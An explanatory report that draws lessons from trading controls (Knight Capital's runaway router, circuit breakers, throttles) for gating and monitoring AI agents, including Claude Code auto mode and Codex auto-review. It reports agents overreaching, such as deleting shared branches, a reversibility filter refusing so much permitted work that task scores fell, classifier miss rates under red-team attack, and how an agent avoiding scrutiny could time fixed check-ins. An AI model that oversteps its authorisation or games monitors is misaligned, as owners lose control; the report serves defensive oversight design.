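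For 118 of the 481 tools compared, the registry's label differed from the one derived from developers' hints, such as "read-only". If approval is required from the compensable class upward, relying on the hints would let through 20 tools that the registry would stop, and would stop 41 that the registry would let through. The 20 include 14 of the 98 tools that the registry rates irreversible. If the same proportions held for the 10,000 actions, about 11 of the 80 irreversible ones would go ahead without a prompt, and there would be roughly 1,200 unnecessary prompts. The real numbers could be very different, since agents use some tools far more than others.

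The registry's labels for how hard each action is to undo are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches. The review matched the draft in 75 cases, rated the action harder to undo in 67 and easier in 6. One AI-assisted reviewer can't establish which labels are right, but most of the disagreements were in the dangerous direction, where the draft may understate how hard the action is to undo.

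A single label for each tool can't be right in every situation. In one test, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and none of the three restored text from a richer editor. An action can also become harder to undo over time. Restoring a saved copy of a file worked when nobody had edited the file since, but it erased a colleague's work in all eight tests where the colleague had made a later edit. Elapsed time matters here because colleagues edit files at their own pace, however fast the agent works.

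Too much caution can also make an agent worse at its task. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives a sequence of calls a reversibility score between 0 and 1, set by its least reversible step, and refuses any sequence that scores below 0.8. In simulated customer service, this raised the average task score in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and business. The best retail agent's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Requiring a person's approval instead would probably lower scores less, because the person could allow some of the calls. The task scores also don't count any harm that the refusals prevented.

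### Trading by volume instead of time

Financial traders have tried counting activity instead of time, and computing a danger signal on that scale. High-frequency trading firms trade by computer, often within fractions of a second. In *The Volume Clock*, Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2012) argue that these firms stand out because they base decisions on the volume traded rather than the clock, not because they are fast. A market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell, might turn over its holdings every 50,000 contracts, whether that takes milliseconds during the day or hours at night. Easley and colleagues compare this to chess, where it would make little sense to move once a minute regardless of the position.

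Sampling by trading volume instead of time also makes prices easier to model. Easley and colleagues sampled price changes in the E-mini S&P 500, a heavily traded contract on the US stock index, once a minute and again each time a fiftieth of an average day's volume had traded. The changes sampled by volume were closer to a normal distribution. A fixed clock mixes busy intervals with quiet ones, which is also why it performed worse in the calculation for an agent with a varying speed.

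Working by the clock also makes people predictable. Around the close of the US stock market, over 8% of each minute's volume came in the first second, nearly five times an even share, and faster traders can profit from the pattern. An agent trying to avoid scrutiny could exploit an hourly check-in in the same way. It could also exploit a check-in every 50 actions by counting them, so the remedy is to randomise the interval, whichever unit the owner chooses.

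Easley and colleagues quote an older objection by the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot. He argued that if prices behave smoothly when measured by trading activity, then activity itself must speed up and slow down unpredictably, so anyone who needs a forecast for tomorrow is no better off. They reply that high-frequency traders never need to convert back to clock time. Human reviewers work office hours, so they do need to convert back.

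### The dispute over VPIN

In *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World* (2012), Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara describe a warning measure called VPIN, the volume-synchronized probability of informed trading. It is meant to show when market makers are losing money to better-informed traders and may withdraw. The method divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, estimates how much of each bucket buyers initiated (B) and how much sellers did (S), and averages the imbalance over the last n buckets:

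VPIN = (|B₁ − S₁| + … + |Bₙ − Sₙ|)/(nV)

A value of 0 means buying and selling were balanced in every bucket, and 1 means each bucket contained only buying or only selling.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US stock prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2010), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, reported that VPIN had indicated rising danger in the hours and days beforehand. They later said regulators could use VPIN, for example, to halt trading when it reached its 90th percentile.

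In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko found that the measure reached its record high after the crash, not before it. In *Reflecting on the VPIN Dispute* (2013), they calculated that the two main versions of VPIN had been higher on 26 and 49 earlier days than they were when the crash began. Halting trading whenever the newer version reached its 90th percentile would have caused more than one halt a week.

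Andersen and Bondarenko's more basic objection is that large price swings automatically raise the newer version of VPIN, because it estimates buying and selling from the size of price changes, and large swings tend to follow one another. After controlling for current volume and volatility, they found that VPIN added nothing to the forecast. They also object that VPIN mixes volume and clock time, since its buckets have equal volume but the main illustrations estimate buying and selling over fixed periods. *Assessing Measures of Order Flow Toxicity via Perfect Trade Classification* (2013) uses exchange records that identify which side initiated more than 99.95% of trades. When they computed VPIN from these records, high values tended to precede calmer trading.

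Easley and colleagues replied in the *Journal of Financial Markets* (2014) that the critics had attacked "a methodology we do not advocate" and that independent research refuted the critics' claims. They said VPIN had stayed above its 99% level for more than an hour before the crash. Andersen and Bondarenko answered that they had tested both versions, that VPIN's levels in that hour were lower, and that the supporting studies had not compared VPIN with simpler predictors.

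Andersen and Bondarenko have the stronger case on forecasting, because a warning measure has to improve on what anyone can already see in the market. Their findings count against the quantity measured on the volume clock, not the clock itself. A risk score for agents should likewise be tested on whether it predicts harm better than a plain count of actions.

### Risk that builds up over several actions

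An agent may find an internal file, move it to a workspace folder and later create a public link to it. A gate can miss this kind of cumulative failure.

A simple safeguard is to track whether an agent has read data. Once it has, a rule tested by Waghmare and Sufi treats any call that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of 2,158 test runs. It would have stopped the harmful action in all 29 attacks that they could trace to a particular action, while asking before every write would have stopped 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it would have produced 1,904 prompts instead of 1,895. All 11 additional catches depended on treating fetching a web page as a possible leak.

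Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, use a trained model instead of a fixed rule. Before each action, a small neural network updates its summary of the run and predicts the state that the action would lead to. It then produces a score h for immediate danger and a score r for signs that danger is approaching, both between 0 and 1. DreamGuard keeps a decaying average of r,

Eₜ = βEₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)rₜ

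where β sets how slowly old evidence fades. It also keeps a plain average of r over the most recent actions, and combines h and the two averages into a total that rises when any of them is high. It blocks the action if h alone passes a limit, and holds the agent if the total passes another. Lin and colleagues set both limits using safe runs, so that only a chosen share of such runs should raise an alarm.

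DreamGuard was trained on part of SafetyDrift, a collection of runs in which risk builds up over several steps, and tested on the rest. It intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs, on average 3.6 steps ahead, and raised false alarms in 3.7% of safe ones. Both percentages would fit a test with only 27 runs of each kind, in which case 3.7% is a single false alarm. On three other collections, with the same limits, DreamGuard caught 74% to 77% of unsafe runs and raised false alarms in 9.8% to 29.4% of safe ones. It takes about 25 milliseconds per call. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, it had a safety rate of 73% and preserved 90% of the agent's usefulness, the best combination among the systems compared.

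False alarms are a problem for risk scores in general. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) compares seven methods on AgentDojo, a set of tests that includes malicious instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. The method it proposes missed 4% of risky cases but flagged 37% of benign ones, and the other methods all flagged at least as many benign cases. If a scorer flagged 37% of the 10,000 actions in the earlier example, the reviewer would get about 3,700 prompts instead of 80.

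Combining scores over time accounts for only part of DreamGuard's performance. When Lin and colleagues removed that step on one of the other collections, the share of unsafe runs caught fell from 77% to 70%, but the share caught before the first hazardous action fell only from 34.8% to 34.2%. They compared DreamGuard with six other guardrails but not with a count of actions, so the question Andersen and Bondarenko asked about VPIN remains open for DreamGuard.

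A decaying average also doesn't track total risk. If every action has a risk score of 0.1, the average settles at 0.1, even though 10,000 such actions carry a thousand times the expected harm of ten. Unless the network raises its scores as small risks accumulate, the owner still needs a separate limit on the running total.

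## How automated trading is limited and halted

Brokers and exchanges have for years limited software that acts faster than people can follow. Some limits are based on the number of orders or trades, and others on price movements. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, had such limits, but they weren't connected to the program it needed to stop.

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight's router, the program that sends its orders to exchanges, was processing 212 small customer orders. In about 45 minutes it produced more than 4 million executions (completed trades), or roughly 1,480 a second. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and lost more than $460 million. If someone had checked the router every hour from the market's opening, the first check would have come about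 15 minutes after this trading ended.

### Why nothing stopped the router

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the cause of the failure in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). The router split each customer order, called the parent, into smaller child orders. An old feature, Power Peg, had once done the same job. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg when the parent order was full. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, so Power Peg would no longer stop when the parent order was full. Knight never retested Power Peg after the change.

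In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician did not copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When orders carrying the switch reached that server on 1 August, Power Peg started and kept sending child orders. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customer orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router.

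Knight's staff could have noticed the problem before the market opened. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the market opened, senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The firm's unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate they would have passed the limit in the first second. But the limit was not linked to the router. The monitoring screen did not show the limit, so the person watching had to know it already. The screen also gave no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy.

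Staff then looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its eventual loss was about $10 million for every minute the router ran, so disconnecting first and investigating afterwards would have been much cheaper.

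### What a cap would have done

If Knight had capped each customer order at 100 executions, the 212 orders would have led to at most 21,200 executions, about 0.5% of the actual number. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $2.4 million. Each order actually led to about 18,900 executions on average, at seven a second, so if all of them had been active from the start, they would have reached the cap after about 14 seconds. Some became active later, so the exact time is uncertain, but the limit on total executions would have been the same.

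The cap of 100 executions is only an illustration. Knight's executions averaged about 100 shares each, so the cap could also have cut off a legitimate order for more than about 10,000 shares, which is the usual weakness of a raw count. The original counter was a better control because nobody had to guess how many executions were normal. It compared the shares traded with the shares ordered. The SEC gave a similar example of a control Knight lacked, one that compares the orders leaving the router with the orders that entered it.

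Knight did have a price control that kept orders within 9.5% of the market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. Even if it had, it would have let through any number of repeated orders at ordinary prices. Checking each order in isolation misses this kind of error, just as a reviewer at a gate can miss a cumulative failure.

### Limits checked on every order

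Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2010), which was meant to prevent such losses. The rule requires brokers to check orders automatically before they reach an exchange. The broker's system must reject any order that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit for the customer or the broker. It must also reject orders that appear to be mistakes because of their price or size, or because they duplicate earlier ones.

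The SEC illustrated the need for automatic checks with the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If two minutes pass before anyone notices, the program will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that keeps working while it waits for a reviewer, but here the orders go out too fast for any human to respond in time.

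Brokers must count orders when they enter them rather than when the orders execute. One commenter wanted to count only executed orders, and the SEC acknowledged that some trading strategies involve many orders but few executions. The SEC kept the stricter count because exposure can build up very quickly. But it lets brokers discount unfilled orders to reflect how likely they are to execute, if the brokers keep checking the accuracy of the model that estimates this likelihood.

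The limit must also cover all routes to the market combined. A broker may divide a customer's $1 million limit among five exchanges, with $200,000 at each, but it may not move any unused part from one exchange to another, so a customer who trades on only one exchange can use only a fifth of the limit. Separate allowances for subagents would have the same drawback.

With limited exceptions, the broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer who trades through the broker's connection can't loosen them.

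The rule did not protect Knight because the firm misjudged its own compliance. Its staff listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that they satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

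### Switching a system off after repeated executions

In the EU, Article 15 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, *Pre-trade controls on order entry*, requires investment firms to limit the price, value and volume of their orders and the number of messages they send to an exchange. Article 15(3) also requires a throttle, which limits how many times an automated system may act. Each firm sets a number of repeated executions in advance. When a strategy reaches that number, the trading system must switch off automatically until a designated member of staff switches it back on.

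This resembles the rule "review every 50 actions", but it also specifies who must respond and what happens if nobody does. The firm chooses the number. A market maker might repeat one strategy thousands of times an hour, while 50 repetitions by a pension fund's trading program could indicate a fault.

The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) explains how ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to apply the article. It followed a review, prompted by a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets, which found that firms' practices differed and were not always robust. The briefing is not binding. In principle, ESMA expects throttles for every financial instrument that a firm trades by algorithm. A firm may leave them out if its strategies don't involve preset repetition, or if another control already serves the same purpose, as long as it gives the reason in its annual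 self-assessment. A firm could therefore meet ESMA's expectations without counting repetitions.

ESMA doesn't suggest a number either, but it expects firms to justify their limits with quantitative data, record how often each control triggers, and revise the limits as markets change. If someone reviews the records, they should reveal any limit set so high that it never triggers.

The briefing also says that limits on individual child orders are not enough, and that firms should compare the running total of child orders with the size of the parent order. ESMA says this is to avoid possible loops, like the one at Knight when Power Peg lost its counter.

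The briefing distinguishes hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops an order, and a trader can't override it or get around it by splitting the order into smaller ones. A soft block warns the trader at a lower threshold. The trader may dismiss the warning, but ESMA recommends that this take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. Repeated soft blocks should trigger an alert to the staff who monitor trading.

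These rules still apply when a person approves each order, because ESMA treats a trade as algorithmic if a program chose its price, timing or quantity. ESMA also notes that some firms now use AI to generate the signals that conventional trading programs act on, often with no human intervention. When setting their limits, these firms should account for the full range of signals the AI might produce.

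### Halts triggered by prices

The limits described so far apply to the orders of one firm or its customers. Exchanges also use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when a measured quantity, usually a price, passes a limit. A price reflects everyone's trading, so the exchange does not need to know whose orders moved it.

For individual US stocks, the Limit Up/Limit Down (LULD) Plan sets a band around the stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For a large company's stock at $25, the band is 5% either way, from $23.75 to $26.25. Trades can't take place outside the band. If buy or sell orders at the edge of the band don't clear within 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The exchange can extend the pause by another five.

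The 15-second wait keeps most disturbances from pausing trading. According to the LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), stocks reached the edge of their bands 97,195 times in 2025, and 10,763 of these events (11%) led to a pause. A rule that paused trading at the first touch could have caused up to nine times as many pauses. An SEC white paper describes the bands as a more finely calibrated replacement for the single-stock circuit breakers introduced in 2010, intended partly to make pauses less frequent.

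The bands apply only from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. In the report it submitted in May 2026, the committee said it was about to propose bands for overnight trading too, because exchanges planned to start it that December.

Market-wide halts depend on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. Falls of 7% and 13% each stop all US stock trading for 15 minutes, unless they occur at or after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day.

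| Control | What triggers it | What stops | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market Access Rule | An order that would pass a credit or capital limit or looks like a mistake | That order | The broker's system rejects the order outright |
| Article 15(3) throttle | A preset number of repeated executions | The trading system | A designated member of staff |
| Single-stock band | 15 seconds at the edge of the band | Trading in that stock | Five minutes, or ten if extended |
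| Market-wide halt, first two levels | A fall of 7% or 13% in the index | All US stock trading | 15 minutes |
| Market-wide halt, third level | A fall of 20% in the index | All US stock trading | The end of the trading day |

Price halts are triggered by a consequence of trading, the change in price, but their length is measured in clock time. A pause measured in trades would never end, because nobody can trade during it. Clock time also suits the purpose of the pause, which is to let people read the news, check their systems and enter new orders. This takes about the same number of minutes however fast the market was moving beforehand.

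Exchanges rely on experience to decide how far the market must fall before trading halts. IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers Part 1* (2020) reports that an earlier version of the market-wide rule failed to halt trading on an occasion when it was generally agreed that it should have. Exchanges then lowered the thresholds and replaced the Dow Jones index with the broader S&P 500. After 2020, an industry group considered lowering the first threshold again, from 7% to 5%, but decided against it because earlier triggers had been too low.

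### Evidence on whether halts help

A five-second halt came at the turning point of the flash crash of 6 May 2010. A fund manager's program had been selling E-mini contracts at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This volume clock made the program sell faster as the market became more disorderly and other firms traded more. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m.

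At 2:45:28 the price fell by 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of only 1,100 contracts, as Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange operator CME, told the US Senate. This triggered an automatic five-second pause, during which traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. The mechanism checks for a possible chain reaction among stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if the price falls to a set level (IFM, 2011). Prices then steadied and began to recover, although the fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51.

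CME Group (2010) says that the pause gave traders time to supply the missing orders and that this ultimately led to the recovery. The timing supports this, since the contract reached its lowest price of the day just as the pause began. But CME was defending its own system, and a single episode can't show how prices would have moved without the pause. The pause also covered only the futures market, and a second shortage of buyers developed in individual stocks at around the same time.

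The halts of 24 August 2015 are less encouraging. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 single-stock halts that day, 1,058 of them in exchange-traded products, which are mostly funds whose shares trade like stocks. Those 1,058 halts affected only 327 products, an average of more than three each, and about 80% of exchange-traded products did not halt at all.

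Other safeguards contributed to the problem by delaying the opening of nearly half the stocks that the funds held, which made it harder for traders to judge what the funds were worth. The delays can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks Nasdaq stocks also swung sharply, and those stocks had opened on time.

Another explanation is that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that restart trading after a halt, which kept the cycle of halts going. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* attributes this view to Eric Noll, who ran the brokerage Convergex. NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* included the idea of a market-wide halt triggered by the number of securities already halted, which would treat many individual halts as a sign of a larger problem.

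The market-wide halts were put to use four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the halt | Fall in the index by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | 12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | 5.2% |

On three of the four days, the index closed below the level that had triggered the halt, so the halts did not end the decline. They were not meant to, since bad news can justify a fall, and a fairer test is whether trading became more orderly. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and their advisers from trading and investment firms, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. Second-to-second swings in quoted prices quickly subsided after trading resumed, and every stock in the index reopened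 within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. However, the exchanges were assessing their own rules, and the swings might have subsided without the halts.

*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* uses a stronger method, difference-in-differences, which compares how two groups change over the same period. Immediately after trading resumed, the halts increased volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices. But they also increased trading volume, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. The study concludes that the halts helped stabilise the market. The two accounts may be compatible if the extra volatility was brief.

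A halt in one market can also push trading into another. Overnight, E-mini futures could fall no more than 5%, but a fund that tracks the same index had no such limit. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, shows the futures price stuck at the 5% limit in March 2020 while the fund kept falling. When the limit lifted, the futures price moved to the level the fund's price had implied, so the limit had hidden part of the decline without preventing it. CME later widened the overnight limit to 7%, the same as the first market-wide threshold.

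The Working Group also found that futures trading halted about a minute after stock trading. Stock exchanges halted automatically, but CME staff halted the related futures by hand after hearing the announcement on a conference call. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during the delay.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

A halt that traders can see coming might cause the fall it is meant to interrupt. Traders who fear being unable to sell during the halt have a reason to sell before it, which pushes the price closer to the threshold that triggers the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect.

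The evidence on whether traders rush to trade before a halt is mixed. The WFE, the industry association of exchanges, studied the March 2020 halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them. This counts against a rush, but three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, so traders had hardly any time to see them coming. The exception was 18 March, when the index fell for about two hours before it reached the threshold.

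Researchers whose work MIT Sloan describes used a broader sample, E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020, and measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. In their theoretical model, the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile as the market nears a threshold, which makes a halt more likely. They report that the data broadly match the model's predictions. Their approach uses every day on which the market moved towards a threshold, so it relies less on four unusual mornings. But markets usually approach a threshold because of bad news, which also makes prices volatile, so it is hard to separate the effect of the news from that of a possible halt.

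On balance, the studies suggest that a halt can help when traders use the time to return with new orders, and that a threshold known in advance probably has some drawback. They do not settle whether markets are better off with halts than without them.

### The objection to fixed rules

In December 2015, the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) proposed detailed limits on automated futures trading, which it later abandoned. The proposal, called Regulation Automated Trading or Regulation AT, would have required checks before each trade at three levels: the trading firm, the firm that processes its trades, and the exchange. A revised version in 2016 reduced the levels to two. Some trading firms would also have had to register with the CFTC and hand over their source code without a subpoena.

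The CFTC voted three to two to withdraw its proposed rules for automated trading (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). Commenters had called them too prescriptive, likely to duplicate existing controls, and more costly than their benefits justified. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, objected that they would have "frozen in time" a list of controls drawn up in 2015. Futures trading volumes had since grown by more than half, and computers had become much faster. The commission instead proposed three general principles that would require exchanges to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions.

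Commissioner Rostin Behnam, who voted against the withdrawal, thought the principles were too vague to change anything. He pointed to September and October 2019, when the volume of data from trading in Eurodollar futures reportedly rose tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties for excessive messages and disconnecting repeat offenders. Behnam thought a rule requiring message limits could have prevented the surge. He also noted that some commenters had criticised Regulation AT for relying too much on principles.

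Tarbert's objection is strongest against a fixed number or a closed list. A fixed limit on messages per second becomes outdated as ordinary trading speeds up, much as an hourly check-in does when an agent gets faster. The objection is weaker against a requirement to have some limit, because exchanges and trading firms were already using such limits voluntarily. Article 15 avoids most of the problem by requiring a throttle and letting each firm choose and update the number. But a firm can choose badly, and a regulator may not find out until something goes wrong.

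### What carries over to AI agents

The control that Knight lost is probably the easiest to copy for agents. If a user asks an agent to send renewal notices to 212 customers, the mail server can refuse the 213th message. The request supplies the limit, so nobody has to estimate a normal number of emails. This works only for tasks that come with a number. A request to fix the failing tests doesn't specify how many files the agent should edit, so the owner has to choose a cap.

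Knight's experience is also a reason to connect the limit to whatever carries out the action. An owner who watches an agent's spending on a dashboard has the same problem as Knight's senior staff, who could see the position growing but had no automatic way to stop it.

Timed pauses work less well for agents than for markets. In a market, thousands of traders have money at stake and can use even a five-second pause to enter orders. An agent that resumes automatically after 15 minutes, without anyone having checked its work, will probably continue with the same mistake. Article 15(3) is the better model for agents, because under it the system stays off until a particular person switches it back on.

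The biggest difference between orders and an agent's actions is that orders are uniform and have prices. A broker can multiply each order's price by its quantity and add up thousands of orders in different stocks to get the total money at risk before any of them executes. An agent's file edits, database queries and emails have no common unit. An owner could assign each a dollar value, but that value would be a guess about harm, as uncertain as d and D in the earlier formulas.

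Trades are also easier to undo than an action like emailing a customer, which can't be reversed once the customer has read the email. Knight could sell the shares it had bought and buy back those it had sold, at a loss of about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. After the halts in March 2020, exchanges cancelled about 5,000 options trades that had gone through too late.

Agents also have no equivalent of the market price, which combines the judgement of everyone trading and updates continuously. The nearest substitutes are signals such as failed payments, error rates and complaints, but these cover only some kinds of harm, and complaints may arrive days later. A circuit breaker like those based on price could still work where one of these signals is fast, for example by stopping an agent when more than 5% of its payments fail.

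Human approval is more practical for agents than for automated trading because agents usually act more slowly. Knight's router averaged about 5.3 million executions an hour, while the agent in the earlier example takes 240 actions an hour. No broker could have a person approve every order at the router's rate, but a person can approve the few actions an agent takes each hour that are hard to undo. If an agent runs a script that sends thousands of emails in a minute, only an automatic limit can stop it in time.

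## Where deployed AI agents stop for approval

Most coding agents stop for approval because of what they are about to do, rather than after a set time or when a counter reaches its limit. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares what several products ask people to approve. Devin, for example, stops after making a plan and again after finishing a change to the code. OpenAI's Codex asks before leaving its sandbox, a restricted part of the computer where it can work freely. Claude Code originally asked before doing almost anything except reading files, a setting Anthropic now calls Manual mode.

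The test-fixing job described earlier, with two test runs, two file reads and an edit, could produce three prompts in Manual mode. Users approve 93% of such prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the actions are probably harmless, but at that rate many users may be approving them without reading closely.

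Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with decisions by a second AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as an optional preview for Team plan customers. It became the default on three plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by 12 November.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* gives the order in which the software considers each action:

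1. The user's or organisation's own rules come first. A rule can allow an action, forbid it or force a prompt.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files in the project folder, go ahead. Edits to a short list of sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings, do not.
3. A classifier, the second AI model, judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.
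4. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way to do the job.

In the test-fixing job, the reads and the edit pass at the second step, and only the two test runs reach the classifier. If the user has already allowed the test command, those runs skip the classifier too. Edits inside the project pass because the user can review and undo them with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.

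The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags the action, the second reasons at length about the same information before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of most calls. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they couldn't influence the classifier to make a bad decision, and the results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier sometimes can't determine where a detail came from, such as whether the agent looked up the ID number of a job it is canceling or made it up.

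The classifier is close to a gate on consequential actions, with a model as the reviewer. It has to decide whether the user authorised the particular action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code), and the agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The default rules also block production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage and the destruction of files that existed before the session, unless the user has specifically asked for them.

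Claude Code's auto mode pauses after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. Claude Code then shows the user a prompt for the blocked action, and auto mode resumes if the user approves it. Users can't change either limit. Both limits count only blocked actions, so an agent that is never blocked can take any number of actions without triggering a pause.

### Errors in both directions

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions.

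| Test set | Actions | Error measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. If one action in a thousand is wrong, as in the earlier examples, the second stage avoids about 810 unnecessary blocks over 10,000 actions and lets through about one more of the ten wrong actions. This trade is worthwhile when the agent can simply retry after an unnecessary block, as it usually can in auto mode, and the extra wrong action does little damage, but not if that action wipes a production database.

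The 17% figure is the most relevant to everyday use but the least certain. It corresponds to about 9 misses out of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misclassified it as authorised by the user. For example, it treated a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites another test, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems also missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

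At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, harmless actions would produce 20 blocks about every 5,000 actions, so a very long session would occasionally reach the 20-block limit and call the person back unnecessarily. Reaching the limit of three blocks in a row through false alarms alone would be extremely rare if they were independent, but they aren't. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems.

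Anthropic has since moved the classifier from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5 and given it more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, attacked the classifier before and after some of these changes. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. These were artificial attacks designed to find weaknesses, so the 7% doesn't replace the 17% measured on real actions.

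Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and if users follow that advice, agents will have more chances to do serious harm in manual mode.

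### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI's Codex has a similar design. Its sandbox lets the agent read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. A second agent reviews any request to go outside those limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the process with a snapshot of OpenAI's internal use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

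Under manual approval, the user would have faced 720 prompts instead of three. A gate on every irreversible action would also produce far more than three, with 80 in the earlier example of 10,000 actions. But a person at that gate would see every irreversible action, while a Codex user sees only some of those that the reviewer has refused.

| | Auto mode in Claude Code | Auto-review in Codex |
|---|---|---|
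| What passes without review | Reads, edits in the project folder, and actions the user's rules allow | Whatever the sandbox and the user's rules permit |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus the agent's visible updates and tool results |
| Limit on blocks | 3 in a row, or 20 in a session | 3 in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews of a turn |
| What happens at the limit | The software asks the person about the action | The software ends the turn |

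The limits in the last two rows come from OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation. A turn in Codex is everything the agent does in response to one message. At OpenAI's denial rate of about 1%, 50 reviews would typically contain at most one denial, so ten would be a sign of trouble. A long session can also slowly reach Anthropic's limit of 20 when nothing unusual has happened.

Trębacz and colleagues report these results:

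| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Real requests to leave the sandbox, approved | 99.1% |
| All real actions that went ahead, including those inside the sandbox | 99.93% |
| Artificial cases of overreach, denied | 90.3% |
| Artificial attacks through hidden instructions, denied | 99.3% |
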